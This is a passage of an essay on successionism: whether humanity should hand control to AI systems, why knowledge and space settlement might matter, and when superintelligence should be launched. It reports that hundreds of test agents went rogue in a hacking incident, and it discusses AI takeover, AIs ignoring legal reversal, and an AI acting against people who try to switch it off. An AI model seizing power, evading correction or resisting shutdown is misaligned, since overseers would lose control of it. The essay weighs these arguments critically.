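| Intelligence | Enough for each decision they take on, and immense superiority to humans before they take most decisions |
| Testing | Success at lower-stakes tasks such as running a company, then a period in which people consult AIs on most high-stakes decisions |

Bentham's Bulldog expects such AIs to be more virtuous than people, much more intelligent, and fast enough to cope with rapid technological change. Human societies have repeatedly made dreadful moral mistakes, such as slavery, and ours is unlikely to be the first to make none. Future mistakes could affect far more beings, since most minds might be digital. Advice from AIs might not be enough to prevent these mistakes, because people often ignore moral arguments they accept. For example, many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong continue to eat it.

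The case for handing off also assumes that most of the future's possible value lies in a few very good outcomes. Some moral theories hold that adding any happy life improves the world, while others require the life to exceed a higher standard. A galaxy full of mildly happy minds could be wonderful under the first kind of theory and bad under the second. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future based on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of one guided by the right values. They expect human control to produce a future with no such guidance, which they guess would have less than a tenth of that value again.

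The argument depends mostly on these guesses, which imply that a human-led future would achieve less than 1 per cent of what is possible. A handoff with a 1 per cent chance of reaching the best outcome would then beat permanent human control, even if a failed handoff were worth nothing. If a human-led future would achieve 30 per cent, the handoff would need a better than 30 per cent chance, and more still if failure could produce something worse than an empty universe. Nobody knows how to measure how much a human-led future would achieve or how likely a handoff is to succeed. If small moral errors really do lose so much value, an AI that confidently applied a slightly mistaken theory to the whole galaxy would also waste nearly everything.

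People could also hand off later, instead of now or never. Bentham's Bulldog says the essay is mainly about whether to hand off, not when, but worries that early measures to prevent a handoff could make it less likely ever to happen.

#### Whether people could check, or change their minds

The philosophical condition is the hardest to verify. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs that sometimes hold moral views that people don't. But a panel of human philosophers may be unable to tell an AI that has discovered a surprising moral truth from one that has made a clever mistake. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that once people have established that an AI is good at philosophy, they can ask it whether its conclusions are objectively true, but that helps only if they have already solved the problem of judging the AI.

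Bentham's Bulldog also compares giving humans a veto over wiser AIs to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But the beginner and Carlsen agree about what counts as winning, whereas much political disagreement is about what to aim for. Similarly, a patient may refuse an operation that an excellent surgeon recommends, because it is her body and she may care more about the next six months than the next ten years.

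Another comparison is with elected representatives, who already make most political decisions for us, though voters can remove them. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that an early handoff should ideally be reversible through a legal process. But once AIs ran the courts and the economy, such a process would work only if they chose to respect it.

Bentham's Bulldog's best reply is that if society created billions of conscious AIs and gave them no vote, a small human minority would be ruling over everyone else. With votes, the AIs would soon make nearly all the decisions, and this would follow from ordinary liberal principles. But people could put off creating such minds in huge numbers until they had worked out how to treat them fairly. Voting would also need new rules, since an AI that could copy itself a million times before an election would otherwise get a million votes. Bentham's Bulldog considers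 a compromise that would leave the solar system to humans and let AIs decide how to use the rest of the universe. That would give humans a secure home if the AIs kept the agreement.

#### Human rulers and AI rulers

Keeping humans in charge has its own dangers. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) that a person who used AI to seize the world might rule worse than an AI that seized power itself. He noted that current models are generally more patient, honest and unselfish than most people. Human evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty, and anyone who tried to take over the world would probably be unusually ruthless.

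Davidson is right that human control isn't automatically good. But an AI's willingness to seize power would suggest that its training had failed, so the politeness of ordinary chatbots is a poor guide to how it would rule. Models that are polite in conversation can also behave very differently when they work on their own. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) mentions that hundreds of OpenAI's test agents went rogue in a hacking incident that July. Even if Davidson's comparison is correct, it shows only that an AI coup might be the lesser of two disasters, which is a good reason to prevent both.

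#### Self-determination

Ruxandra Teslo objects to handing over control even to a benevolent AI. She is responding partly to an idea that the blogger Scott Alexander calls "God", in which people become convinced that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that an AI is fully aligned. She also asks what democracy would mean afterwards, and when most of humanity would have agreed to the change. People would live in comfort but would no longer decide the direction of their civilisation.

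Suppose a woman's father always knew which job, city and husband would suit her best, and arranged all three. Her life might go very well, but she would have good reason to feel it wasn't fully hers. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that having a say in government may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions, and that any further value it has could not outweigh the interests of billions of digital minds per human. Someone who accepts the first claim has little reason to resist a trustworthy handoff. But many people value governing themselves for its own sake, and they would lose something in a handoff even if every decision improved.

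This disagreement became public in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. She wrote that, in their view, once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than people, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. Self-driving cars are the usual example. Sam Altman, by contrast, had said he wanted people to "have the agency over the future".

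Dario Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). In the full statement, which thezvi reproduces, he compares government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have always said it makes faster and better decisions. He distinguishes government by AI from letting AI carry out particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug.

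That distinction is sensible, since an AI can drive a car safely without writing the traffic laws. Some tasks are harder to classify. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) observes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. In a 2024 essay, for instance, he described an economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He presented this as only one possibility and said the AIs might derive their judgements from human values, but deciding how to distribute resources is a large part of governing.

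Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. He also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published her essay, so the figure is a rough impression. Being resigned to a handover is also different from supporting one.

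Thezvi finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements, but thinks neither Amodei nor his rivals have a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence. Thezvi considers not building superintelligence at all the only less doomed alternative to a handover. If thezvi is right, a company could sincerely reject a handover and still bring one about by continuing its work.

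## Knowledge and expansion as goals in themselves

Most successionists want more than happy machines. They also expect the machines to work out the laws of nature and settle the galaxy, and for some this is the only goal. When Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, he made understanding the universe its aim. He wants SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, to carry consciousness to the stars. Anyone prepared to risk humanity for such aims has to explain why they are worth pursuing.

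People give four main reasons for pursuing knowledge and settling space, and often mix them. Knowledge and settlement might increase well-being, by curing diseases and making room for more happy lives. They might protect against extinction, because a disaster on one planet would not reach the others. They might be achievements that are good in themselves, which philosophers call perfectionism. Or they might give the universe observers who can know and enjoy it.

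Three imaginary cases show how these answers differ. In one, a machine that feels nothing completes physics. In another, physicists have no fundamental laws left to find. In the last, self-copying probes fill the galaxy with nobody aboard.

| Reason | An unconscious machine completes physics | Physics comes to an end | Probes fill the galaxy with nobody aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Good only if the results help someone | Little lost, since most useful inventions need no new fundamental laws | Worthless |
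| Insurance | Good if the results help to prevent disasters | Little lost | Useless, unless the probes prepare a home for living people or minds |
| Achievement | Disputed | A great aim has gone, and others must replace it | A feat by the engineers who built the first probe |
| Observers | Worthless if nobody ever reads the results | Little lost, since there is still plenty to see | Worthless |

### Whether knowledge needs a knower

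The philosopher W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that knowledge has final value, meaning that it is worth having for its own sake. He imagined two universes with equal virtue and pleasure, where people in one understand the laws of nature far better than people in the other. He thought nobody could doubt that the universe with more understanding was better.

But both of Ross's universes have people in them, so his comparison doesn't show that a correct theory has any value on a hard disk that nobody will ever read. Karl Popper held that books can contain knowledge even if nobody knows it. That may be a correct use of the word, but a medical library does nobody any good in a city where everyone is dead. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that anything able to create new explanations is a person, so he would deny that machines could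 create them in a universe without people. Programs that find new proofs already cast some doubt on that claim, because there is no agreed sign that they have an inner life.

Perfectionists disagree about the unconscious machine because they disagree about what makes an achievement valuable. Gwen Bradford argues in *Achievement* (2015) that an achievement has to be difficult. By that standard, a superintelligence that solved physics without effort would have achieved less than a schoolchild who struggles through her first proof. It also matters who does the work. A student whose father writes her dissertation has achieved nothing, even if the dissertation is good. A perfectionist who cares about human achievement therefore has a reason to keep people doing science, even if machines could do it faster.

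Unmanned probes wouldn't satisfy people who want the galaxy to have observers. Max Tegmark argues in *Life 3.0* that conscious beings give the universe its meaning, and that a galaxy is beautiful only because somebody experiences it. G. E. Moore took the opposite view in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He imagined a beautiful world and a heap of filth, neither of which anyone would ever see, and judged that the beautiful one would still be better. Even on Moore's view, unmanned probes would improve the galaxy only if the factories they built were more beautiful than the asteroids they replaced.

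If Tegmark is right, people have an excellent reason to preserve consciousness but a much weaker reason to spread it, because they can admire Saturn's rings from Earth. Deutsch thinks people matter on a cosmic scale because they can explain things and then change them. For example, nobody can predict what the Sun will look like in several billion years without knowing whether somebody will have learned to alter it. But this shows only that intelligent beings can have enormous effects, which can be terrible.

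### A second home for the candle

At Davos in January 2026, Musk described humanity as a "tiny candle of consciousness that could easily go out". Condon and O'Brien (2026) link this image to his long-standing wish to settle other planets in case a disaster strikes Earth.

A second planet protects people only against disasters that strike one planet at a time. Suppose that in a given century each of two planets has a 10 per cent chance of a local disaster that kills everyone there. If the disasters are independent, the chance of losing both planets is 1 per cent. If there is also a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that would kill everyone on every planet, the chance rises to about 6 per cent. A third planet would reduce it to about 5.1 per cent, and adding more could not bring it below 5 per cent.

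An asteroid would strike only one planet, but a hostile superintelligence might not be confined to one, since machines able to cross the galaxy could certainly reach Mars. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, Musk put the odds of AI contributing to human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* (2026). A Mars colony would do little to reduce that risk, and might increase it if building the colony required rapid progress in AI.

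The case for expansion as insurance also weakens as settlement proceeds. A few dozen self-sufficient settlements around different stars would give nearly all the protection available, and the hundred-billionth would add almost none. The case also depends on what the insurance is meant to protect. If the aim is to preserve consciousness of any kind, machines could do that, but a galaxy of machines would not preserve humanity.

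### Whether discovery could run out

Wanting to understand the universe isn't automatically a reason to fill it. Two happy people enjoy twice as much happiness as one, but a second copy of a theorem adds no new knowledge. Once one civilisation has found the laws of physics, it can send them to its colonies at the speed of light.

Some experiments, however, might need a lot of room. Physicists expect that gravity and quantum theory have to merge at the Planck energy, about 10¹⁶ trillion electronvolts. The Large Hadron Collider, the ring near Geneva where physicists smash protons together, is 27 kilometres around and was designed to give each proton 7 trillion electronvolts. With the same magnets, a ring that reached the Planck energy would be about 5,000 light years around. Physicists might find a better method that doesn't need such a ring, and they may be able to learn some of the answers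 from light from the early universe. But if knowledge of the deepest laws has great value, the possibility of needing such large experiments is a reason to want more than one planet's resources.

Nobody knows whether fundamental physics has an end. Deutsch argues that even a complete set of laws would leave more science to do. The rules of chess fit on a page, but centuries of study haven't exhausted the game. Mathematics can't run out either. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and a machine can check proofs from it, some true statements are unprovable from those axioms.

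However, the truths worth knowing may be limited. Pi has infinitely many digits, but few people would cross a galaxy to learn more of them. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers whether interesting discoveries become rarer over time. Humanity could discover evolution by natural selection only once. He observes the same pattern in a single life. A baby learns that it has a body, that other people exist and that objects persist when hidden, and nothing an adult learns is likely to change her picture of the world as much. Yet most adults don't think infancy was the best part of their lives. They may experience less novelty than a baby, but they have friendships, work and music, which remain valuable without it.

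If physics did come to an end, a civilisation that valued its members' lives as well as discovery could celebrate and carry on, but it would have nothing left to do if discovery had been its only purpose.

### Musk's sentient sun

Musk has appealed to several of these reasons at once. Announcing on 2 February 2026 that SpaceX had acquired xAI, he described the mission as building "a sentient sun to understand the Universe and extend the light of consciousness" (Fortune, 2026). The plan was to put a million satellites in orbit as data centres. Musk called them a first step towards a Kardashev Type II civilisation, which harnesses its star's full power. According to Telecompetitor's *SpaceX acquires xAI as Musk eyes space based data centers*, they would also support AI services for billions of people and help in "ensuring humanity's multi-planetary future".

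Musk saw a way to launch enough satellites from Earth each year to add a terawatt of computing power. At that rate, harnessing the Sun's full output would take about 400 trillion years. If the annual launches doubled every year, it would take about half a century, though the satellites would soon require more material than rockets could carry from Earth.

The announcement treats machines that understand the universe and people who live on several planets as parts of one project. The two could easily be separated, because a sentient sun would not need human passengers. Other remarks by Musk make it harder to tell which part he would give up. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls that on 3 August 2014 he tweeted "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. In early 2026 he said flatly that humans are that boot loader, according to The News International's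 *Elon Musk* (2026). He also predicted that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would be the first von Neumann machine able to build a civilisation by itself on any viable planet. In early October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

Mother Jones took the October post to mean that humanity would fulfil its purpose by building an AI that tramples everyone on its way to the stars. It also asked xAI whether successionism was company policy and received no immediate answer. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gave a milder reading, in which Musk had recast his old warning as a possible success but still stressed the risks of AI. Months before the post, thezvi (2026) concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk didn't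 seem very concerned about human survival, provided the AIs were conscious and intelligent.

Musk's statements since then suggest the opposite view. In an interview with Tablet magazine on 1 December, he said he wanted a future in which humanity and AI both thrive, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026). He also brought up his old dispute with Larry Page about speciesism. Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026) reports that, by Musk's account, this dispute prompted him to create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

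The bootloader metaphor is ambiguous. A computer keeps its bootloader after starting up because it needs it the next time, but a bootloader has no purpose apart from starting something else and doesn't control what the computer does afterwards. This lack of control fits Musk's other predictions well. He told The Economist that it was hard to imagine a chimpanzee in charge of humans, and he expects people to lose meaningful control to AI within about ten years. He seems to hope that humans will survive while accepting that they won't rule. It is harder to tell how much he would sacrifice for their survival, particularly since thezvi warns that Musk often makes statements he must know are false.

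### Whether a curious AI would keep people

In a 2023 interview with Tucker Carlson, Musk said that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to destroy humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. He compared this to how humans could wipe out chimpanzees but prefer to have them around. On this view, giving an AI the right kind of curiosity would also make it safe.

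People sometimes mistreat what interests them, so humanity may not be treated well just because it is more interesting than most rocks. In the 1950s and 1960s, the psychologist Harry Harlow took infant monkeys from their mothers and kept some of them in isolation for months. He was fascinated by affection and wanted to learn what happened to animals deprived of it, and a researcher less interested in monkeys would have done them less harm.

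An AI that is curious about human beings may also need very few of them. Scientists find the smallpox virus interesting, and two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still store it, but nobody wants it to spread again. An AI might similarly keep a few thousand people, or only human DNA and a good set of recordings.

In machine learning, moreover, curiosity has a technical meaning that gives people no special place. In a design that Deepak Pathak and colleagues published in 2017, a program predicts what it will observe next and earns a reward that grows with its error. In simplified form,

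reward = (predicted observation − actual observation)².

The program therefore seeks out whatever it can't yet predict and moves on once it can. In a 2018 experiment, Yuri Burda and colleagues put a virtual television in a maze and let such a program change the channel at random. Its progress through the maze slowed sharply because it could never predict what the television would show next. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be curious in this way. If it were, it would lose interest in people once it could predict their behaviour well enough, but it would stay interested in random static.

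Musk could answer that a superintelligence would give up very little by protecting people. Earth receives only a tiny share of the Sun's light, so even a mild interest in living humans might be enough for the AI to leave the planet alone. This makes his argument much stronger, but it applies best to an AI that has already spread into space. At first, Earth would be the AI's only source of materials and electricity, and people might try to switch it off.

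The example of chimpanzees isn't very reassuring either. They are endangered, mainly because people hunt them, cut down their forests and spread diseases to them, and American laboratories experimented on them for decades. People who protect chimpanzees usually care what happens to them, even though some find them no more interesting than octopuses. That leaves the problem of making an AI care about people, which curiosity was supposed to solve.

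Musk may partly agree that curiosity alone wouldn't guarantee that AI treats people well. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "imbue AI" with American values, including freedom of thought and action.

### When more becomes a duty

Unlike knowledge, happiness gives an obvious reason to keep expanding. On the total view, a happy life improves the world wherever somebody lives it, so an unused star that could have supported happy minds is a loss. If people also have a duty to bring about the best outcome they can, they have a duty to settle the star. Since the number of possible future lives is vast, this duty could outweigh almost anything people now care about.

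The second premise is much stronger than the first. Many people who think a happy child makes the world better don't think a childless couple has done anything wrong. They can accept that a populated galaxy would be wonderful and still deny that anyone has to populate it.

Supporters of person-affecting views also reject the first premise. They think leaving a star empty deprives nobody, because someone who never exists can't be deprived of anything. They may still support settlement because it would help people who exist or will exist anyway, for instance by giving them new materials or a refuge. Most also accept that creating miserable beings would be wrong, which is difficult to combine with the claim that creating happy ones isn't good in itself. Under a strict version of a view holding both positions, a risk of creating even a few miserable lives would count heavily against settling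 the galaxy.

Pluralists recognise several goods, such as happiness, knowledge, friendship and beauty, and deny that they can be combined on a single scale. On this view, filling the galaxy might add a great deal of happiness but destroy something else of value, such as the microbes on a distant moon or an untouched world. A pluralist can agree with Ross about the value of knowledge without accepting that people may break promises or violate rights to get more of it.

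On satiable views, there comes a point at which more resources add little or nothing. Suppose that the value of a future with n settled star systems is

V = 100 × n / (n + 1).

One system is then worth 50 points, 99 systems are worth 99, and the entire galaxy is worth just under 100. Suppose one option is certain to keep 99 systems, while a gamble has a 1 per cent chance of winning all hundred billion and otherwise leaves nothing. Under the satiable formula, the safe option is worth 99 points and the gamble about 1. On a total view where every system is equally valuable, the gamble is about ten million times better.

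A strange consequence of this caution is that, if value levels off as happy systems accumulate, whether another system is worth settling could depend on how many happy aliens live in galaxies nobody will ever visit. If suffering levelled off in the same way, torture on one more planet would hardly matter when so many others are doing well, which is a monstrous conclusion. A defender of satiability can answer that only the value of good things levels off, while suffering always counts in full. That avoids the monstrous conclusion, but the value of settling another system could still depend on those distant aliens.

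In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom imagines a civilisation with mature technology, in which machines perform every useful task better than humans, and asks what people would do if their work were no longer needed. He suggests that life could still contain pleasure, rich experience, activities that people enjoy for their own sake, purposes they adopt deliberately, and ties to their culture and traditions. Games show how adopted purposes work. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts a rule against it because she wants to play golf.

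People can live a good life of this kind without settling space or discovering new laws of physics. A single planet might provide it for billions of people for as long as its star lasted. Bostrom notes that altruistic ambitions are harder to satisfy. One person can consume only so much, but someone who wants as many happy lives as possible can always use another galaxy. A compromise like the one Bentham's Bulldog considers, which keeps the solar system for humans, could therefore suit people with either personal or altruistic ambitions, provided that nobody filled the rest of the universe with suffering.

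### The charge of eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, and Émile P. Torres argue in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) that the desire for a machine utopia has ugly origins. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism (an early form of transhumanism that prized endless growth), singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect runaway progress in AI, and the rationalists here are an online community that tries to reason better, especially about AI.

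Gebru and Torres trace these movements to the eugenics of the early twentieth century, whose supporters wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres argue that the same wish to replace ordinary people with superior ones now drives the race to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most things people can. They recommend building systems for specific, well-defined tasks instead.

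An idea can outgrow its origins. Early statistics also owed much to eugenicists, including R. A. Fisher, and researchers still use it to analyse medical trials. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend a left-wing transhumanism, objected in 2023 that the TESCREAL label works like a conspiracy theory and overlooks futurists who want technology to reduce inequality. The label also groups people who want superintelligence immediately with people who want governments to ban it. More recently, Torres has described it as a name for the "dominant, orthodox Silicon Valley worldview", which makes it even broader and less useful for predicting what anyone will do.

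The charge is stronger when it concerns how people rank lives. According to Torres, Eliezer Yudkowsky once wondered aloud whether humans might be "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around, and compared continuing to have biological humans in a posthuman world with choosing to have a disabled child. If Torres represents him accurately, the comparison assumes, as eugenicists did, that some kinds of people shouldn't come into existence because better ones could. Derek Shiller's argument that humanity should make way for artificial beings with better lives also depends on such a ranking.

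Judging a life less fortunate is very different from forcing someone to give it up. Under eugenic laws, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them poor or disabled. A transhumanist who only wants permission to alter her own body threatens nobody in that way. A company that builds humanity's replacement without asking is much closer to the eugenicists, because the people it replaces would have no chance to refuse.

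### War and tyranny in space

The political scientist Daniel Deudney objects to expansion because of what settlers might do to one another. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he argues that space enthusiasts overlook the most important result of rocketry so far, the ballistic missile. It can carry nuclear warheads to another continent in about half an hour, which leaves governments little time to discover that a warning is false.

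He expects larger rockets to bring larger dangers. A spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Asteroids the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs hit Earth roughly once in a hundred million years, or about a one-in-a-million chance per century. If the ability to steer asteroids created even a slightly greater chance that someone would cause such an impact, deliberately or by accident, people would be safer without it.

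Deudney also fears tyranny, because settlers on Mars would depend on machines for air, and whoever controlled the air could control them. As populations on different worlds adapted to local conditions, they might become different species with little sympathy for one another. He would give up large-scale colonisation, at least for a very long time, but continue to use space for things like monitoring Earth's climate and verifying arms-control agreements.

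Artificial minds would not need air, but they might face something worse, because someone who controlled the computers they ran on could pause them, copy them or edit their memories. Distance offers settlers more protection from a tyrant, since an attack on another star would take years even at close to light speed. Deudney's opponents can also point out that a single tyrant could rule a civilisation confined to Earth, with nobody outside to help.

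But fast spacecraft are also weapons. At half the speed of light, each kilogram carries as much energy as about 3.3 megatons of TNT. The fission-powered probe in Armstrong and Sandberg's design weighs 35 tons at launch. If it failed to brake and hit a planet, the accident could look exactly like an attack, because it would release the energy of more than 100,000 megatons of TNT, far more than all the world's nuclear weapons combined.

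These dangers undermine the assumption that spreading out automatically makes a civilisation safer, though they don't show that people should stay on Earth for ever. Deudney's warning applies most strongly to the next few centuries, when rival settlements would be close enough to threaten one another and would still provide only partial insurance.

### Salvation by machine

Some critics think these visions of the future are really religion. In his Tablet interview, Musk made several remarks they could cite. He told an old joke in which researchers ask a series of smarter and smarter machines whether there is a God, until one replies that there is now. He also predicted that some people would worship superintelligence, because people will worship almost anything.

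Scholars had noticed the resemblance long before. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traced the link between invention and spiritual hopes back to the Middle Ages. La Nación's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’* summarises his account of the Benedictine and Cistercian monks, who mechanised their work partly because they believed innovation could bring people closer to perfection. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared the work of writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Both describe a corrupt or limited world that will soon give way to a perfect one, where the faithful receive new bodies. For Nikolai Fedorov, a devout Orthodox Christian, the link was explicit, since he treated the resurrection of the dead as an engineering project.

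The comparison with religion can explain why people might believe in a machine paradise on weak evidence, and why some would accept heavy losses now for a promised future. But the resemblance doesn't make a forecast false, since warnings about nuclear war also describe the end of the world and nuclear weapons are real.

Pope Leo XIV worries about those losses. In *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), he distinguishes transhumanism, which seeks to enhance people, from posthumanism, which seeks to surpass them. According to La Nación, he argues that a society that treats humanity as a defect to correct will find it easier to regard some lives as less useful and to justify "necessary sacrifices" in the name of progress.

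Secolo d'Italia's *Tra Babele e Gerusalemme* (2026) quotes him recognising in these movements a desire that Christians share for a fuller life, with less frailty and suffering. He believes the Incarnation, in which God became human, offers another way to fulfil this desire. The Vatican's *Quo vadis, humanitas* (2026), published two months earlier, likewise begins its discussion of transhumanism with the idea that people shape their identity from the body they are given.

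A transhumanist could reply that doctors routinely correct human defects. Someone who wears glasses doesn't think short-sighted people are worth less, and someone who wanted to live for 300 years needn't think less of those who die at 80. Leo's warning fits posthumanism better, because people who regard humanity as a stage to leave behind may well see those who remain human as obstacles.

The encyclical also says that artificial intelligences don't have experiences. If that stays true, a galaxy of machines would have no observers, and most successionists would have to agree with Leo that it was not a triumph. If machines came to have experiences, Leo would need another reason to give humans a special place. The Incarnation provides one for Catholics, but it is unlikely to persuade successionists who don't believe in it.

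## What delay costs and what haste risks

Someone who wants happy minds to fill the galaxy still has to decide how soon to begin. On the total view, every unused star is a loss, and Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste* how much is lost by waiting.

Bostrom considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumed it has about 10¹³ stars. By one estimate, machines around a single star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, while a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore run about 10³⁸ human minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer for each second. For readers who doubt that software can be a person, he also counted biological humans, at ten billion per star. By that count, each second of delay means more than ten trillion fewer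 lives.

These figures assume that the lives would be worth living, that more good lives are better than fewer, and that lives in the distant future count as much as lives today. Bostrom argues that the loss would still be enormous under weaker versions of the last two assumptions.

Bostrom calculated that, on the total view, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, so he did not conclude that people should hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can probably change the date of settlement by only years or decades. A ten-year delay would therefore lose only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would eliminate. The term "astronomical waste" strictly means the loss from expanding late, but writers often use it for the loss if humanity never expands, according to the Effective Altruism Forum entry of that name.

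On a person-affecting view, speed matters more. Bostrom reasoned that extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person alive, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. But if people alive today might survive long enough to enjoy a vast future, every year of delay means some of them die before it arrives. He thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of their surviving that long below 1 per cent.

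### When to stop waiting

Suppose that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and disease, and a failed one would kill everyone. To benefit, a person must still be alive at the launch, and the launch must succeed. If S(t) is her chance of being alive at time t and p(t) is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens then, her overall chance is

S(t) × (1 − p(t)).

Let m be the yearly death rate, so that S shrinks by a fraction m each year. The overall chance then changes at the rate

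S(t) × [−p′(t) − m(1 − p(t))],

where −p′(t) is the speed at which the risk is falling. Waiting improves her chance as long as −p′(t) is greater than m(1 − p(t)).

Suppose a woman has a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, and launching superintelligence now carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster. Her chance of living to see a safe launch is 80 per cent. If the risk stayed the same, waiting a year would lower that chance by 1 per cent of 80 per cent, or 0.8 percentage points. If the risk is falling by 2 points a year, she should wait. After ten years the risk would be gone, and her chance would have risen to about 90 per cent. If the risk is falling by only half a point a year, she should want the launch now, because waiting ten years would reduce her chance to about 77 per cent.

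Risk will probably fall quickly at first and then more slowly, since researchers tend to solve the easier problems first. If it starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best wait is about eight years. By then the risk is just under 9 per cent, and another year of safety work would save fewer lives than disease and old age would take.

This simple rule gives no value to life before the launch, so under it even a healthy young person should want to launch immediately if the risk were stuck at 99 per cent. It ignores how long or how good life would be afterwards and gives everyone the same death rate. It also assumes that success would benefit everyone and that somebody can choose the date.

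### Waiting for the sake of the whole future

On the total view, the deaths of particular people matter much less to the timing, because others can live in their place. The timing depends mainly on how much of the future a year's delay destroys. Cosmic expansion removes one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies each year. If that were the only loss, waiting would be worthwhile even if the launch risk fell by just one percentage point every 60 million years.

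But a civilisation also has to survive the wait. Suppose that nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers have a 1 per cent chance per century of destroying it, and that a successful superintelligence would end those dangers. Until then, the dangers would reduce the expected future about 500,000 times as fast as the loss of galaxies does.

| Cost of delay | Yearly loss (m) | Longest wait worth accepting to cut launch risk from 20% to 19% |
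|---|---|---|
| People now alive die | 1% | 15 months |
| Other disasters might end civilisation (1% chance per century) | 0.01% | 124 years |
| Galaxies move out of reach | 0.00000002% | 62 million years |

Bostrom's 10 million years is therefore a cautious estimate if we consider only galaxies, but far too long if other dangers are at all serious. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) similarly weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the continuing risk of other disasters. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and worried that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

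The launch risk itself may also be lower on the total view, which need not count replacement by happy machines as a catastrophe.

### Bostrom's case for existing people

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the question from a person-affecting view and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient, but the disease will kill her without it. Likewise, about 170,000 people die every day while humanity waits.

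His simplest model assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, they would have about 1,400. Launching with a risk x of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. This striking figure depends heavily on the medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. If it had a one-in-ten chance of providing the full 1,400 years and otherwise added nothing, the limit would be 77 per cent.

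Bostrom then allows the risk to fall while people wait. If p₀ is the risk today and r the rate at which it declines, the best launch date is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where m₀ is the death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the death rate afterwards (1/1,400). Unlike the simple rule, this formula gives some value to the years people live while they wait. The web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the results, including these:

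| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its level | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay makes sense only if the risk is high and falls at a moderate rate. If the risk falls very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it hardly falls, waiting usually achieves too little.

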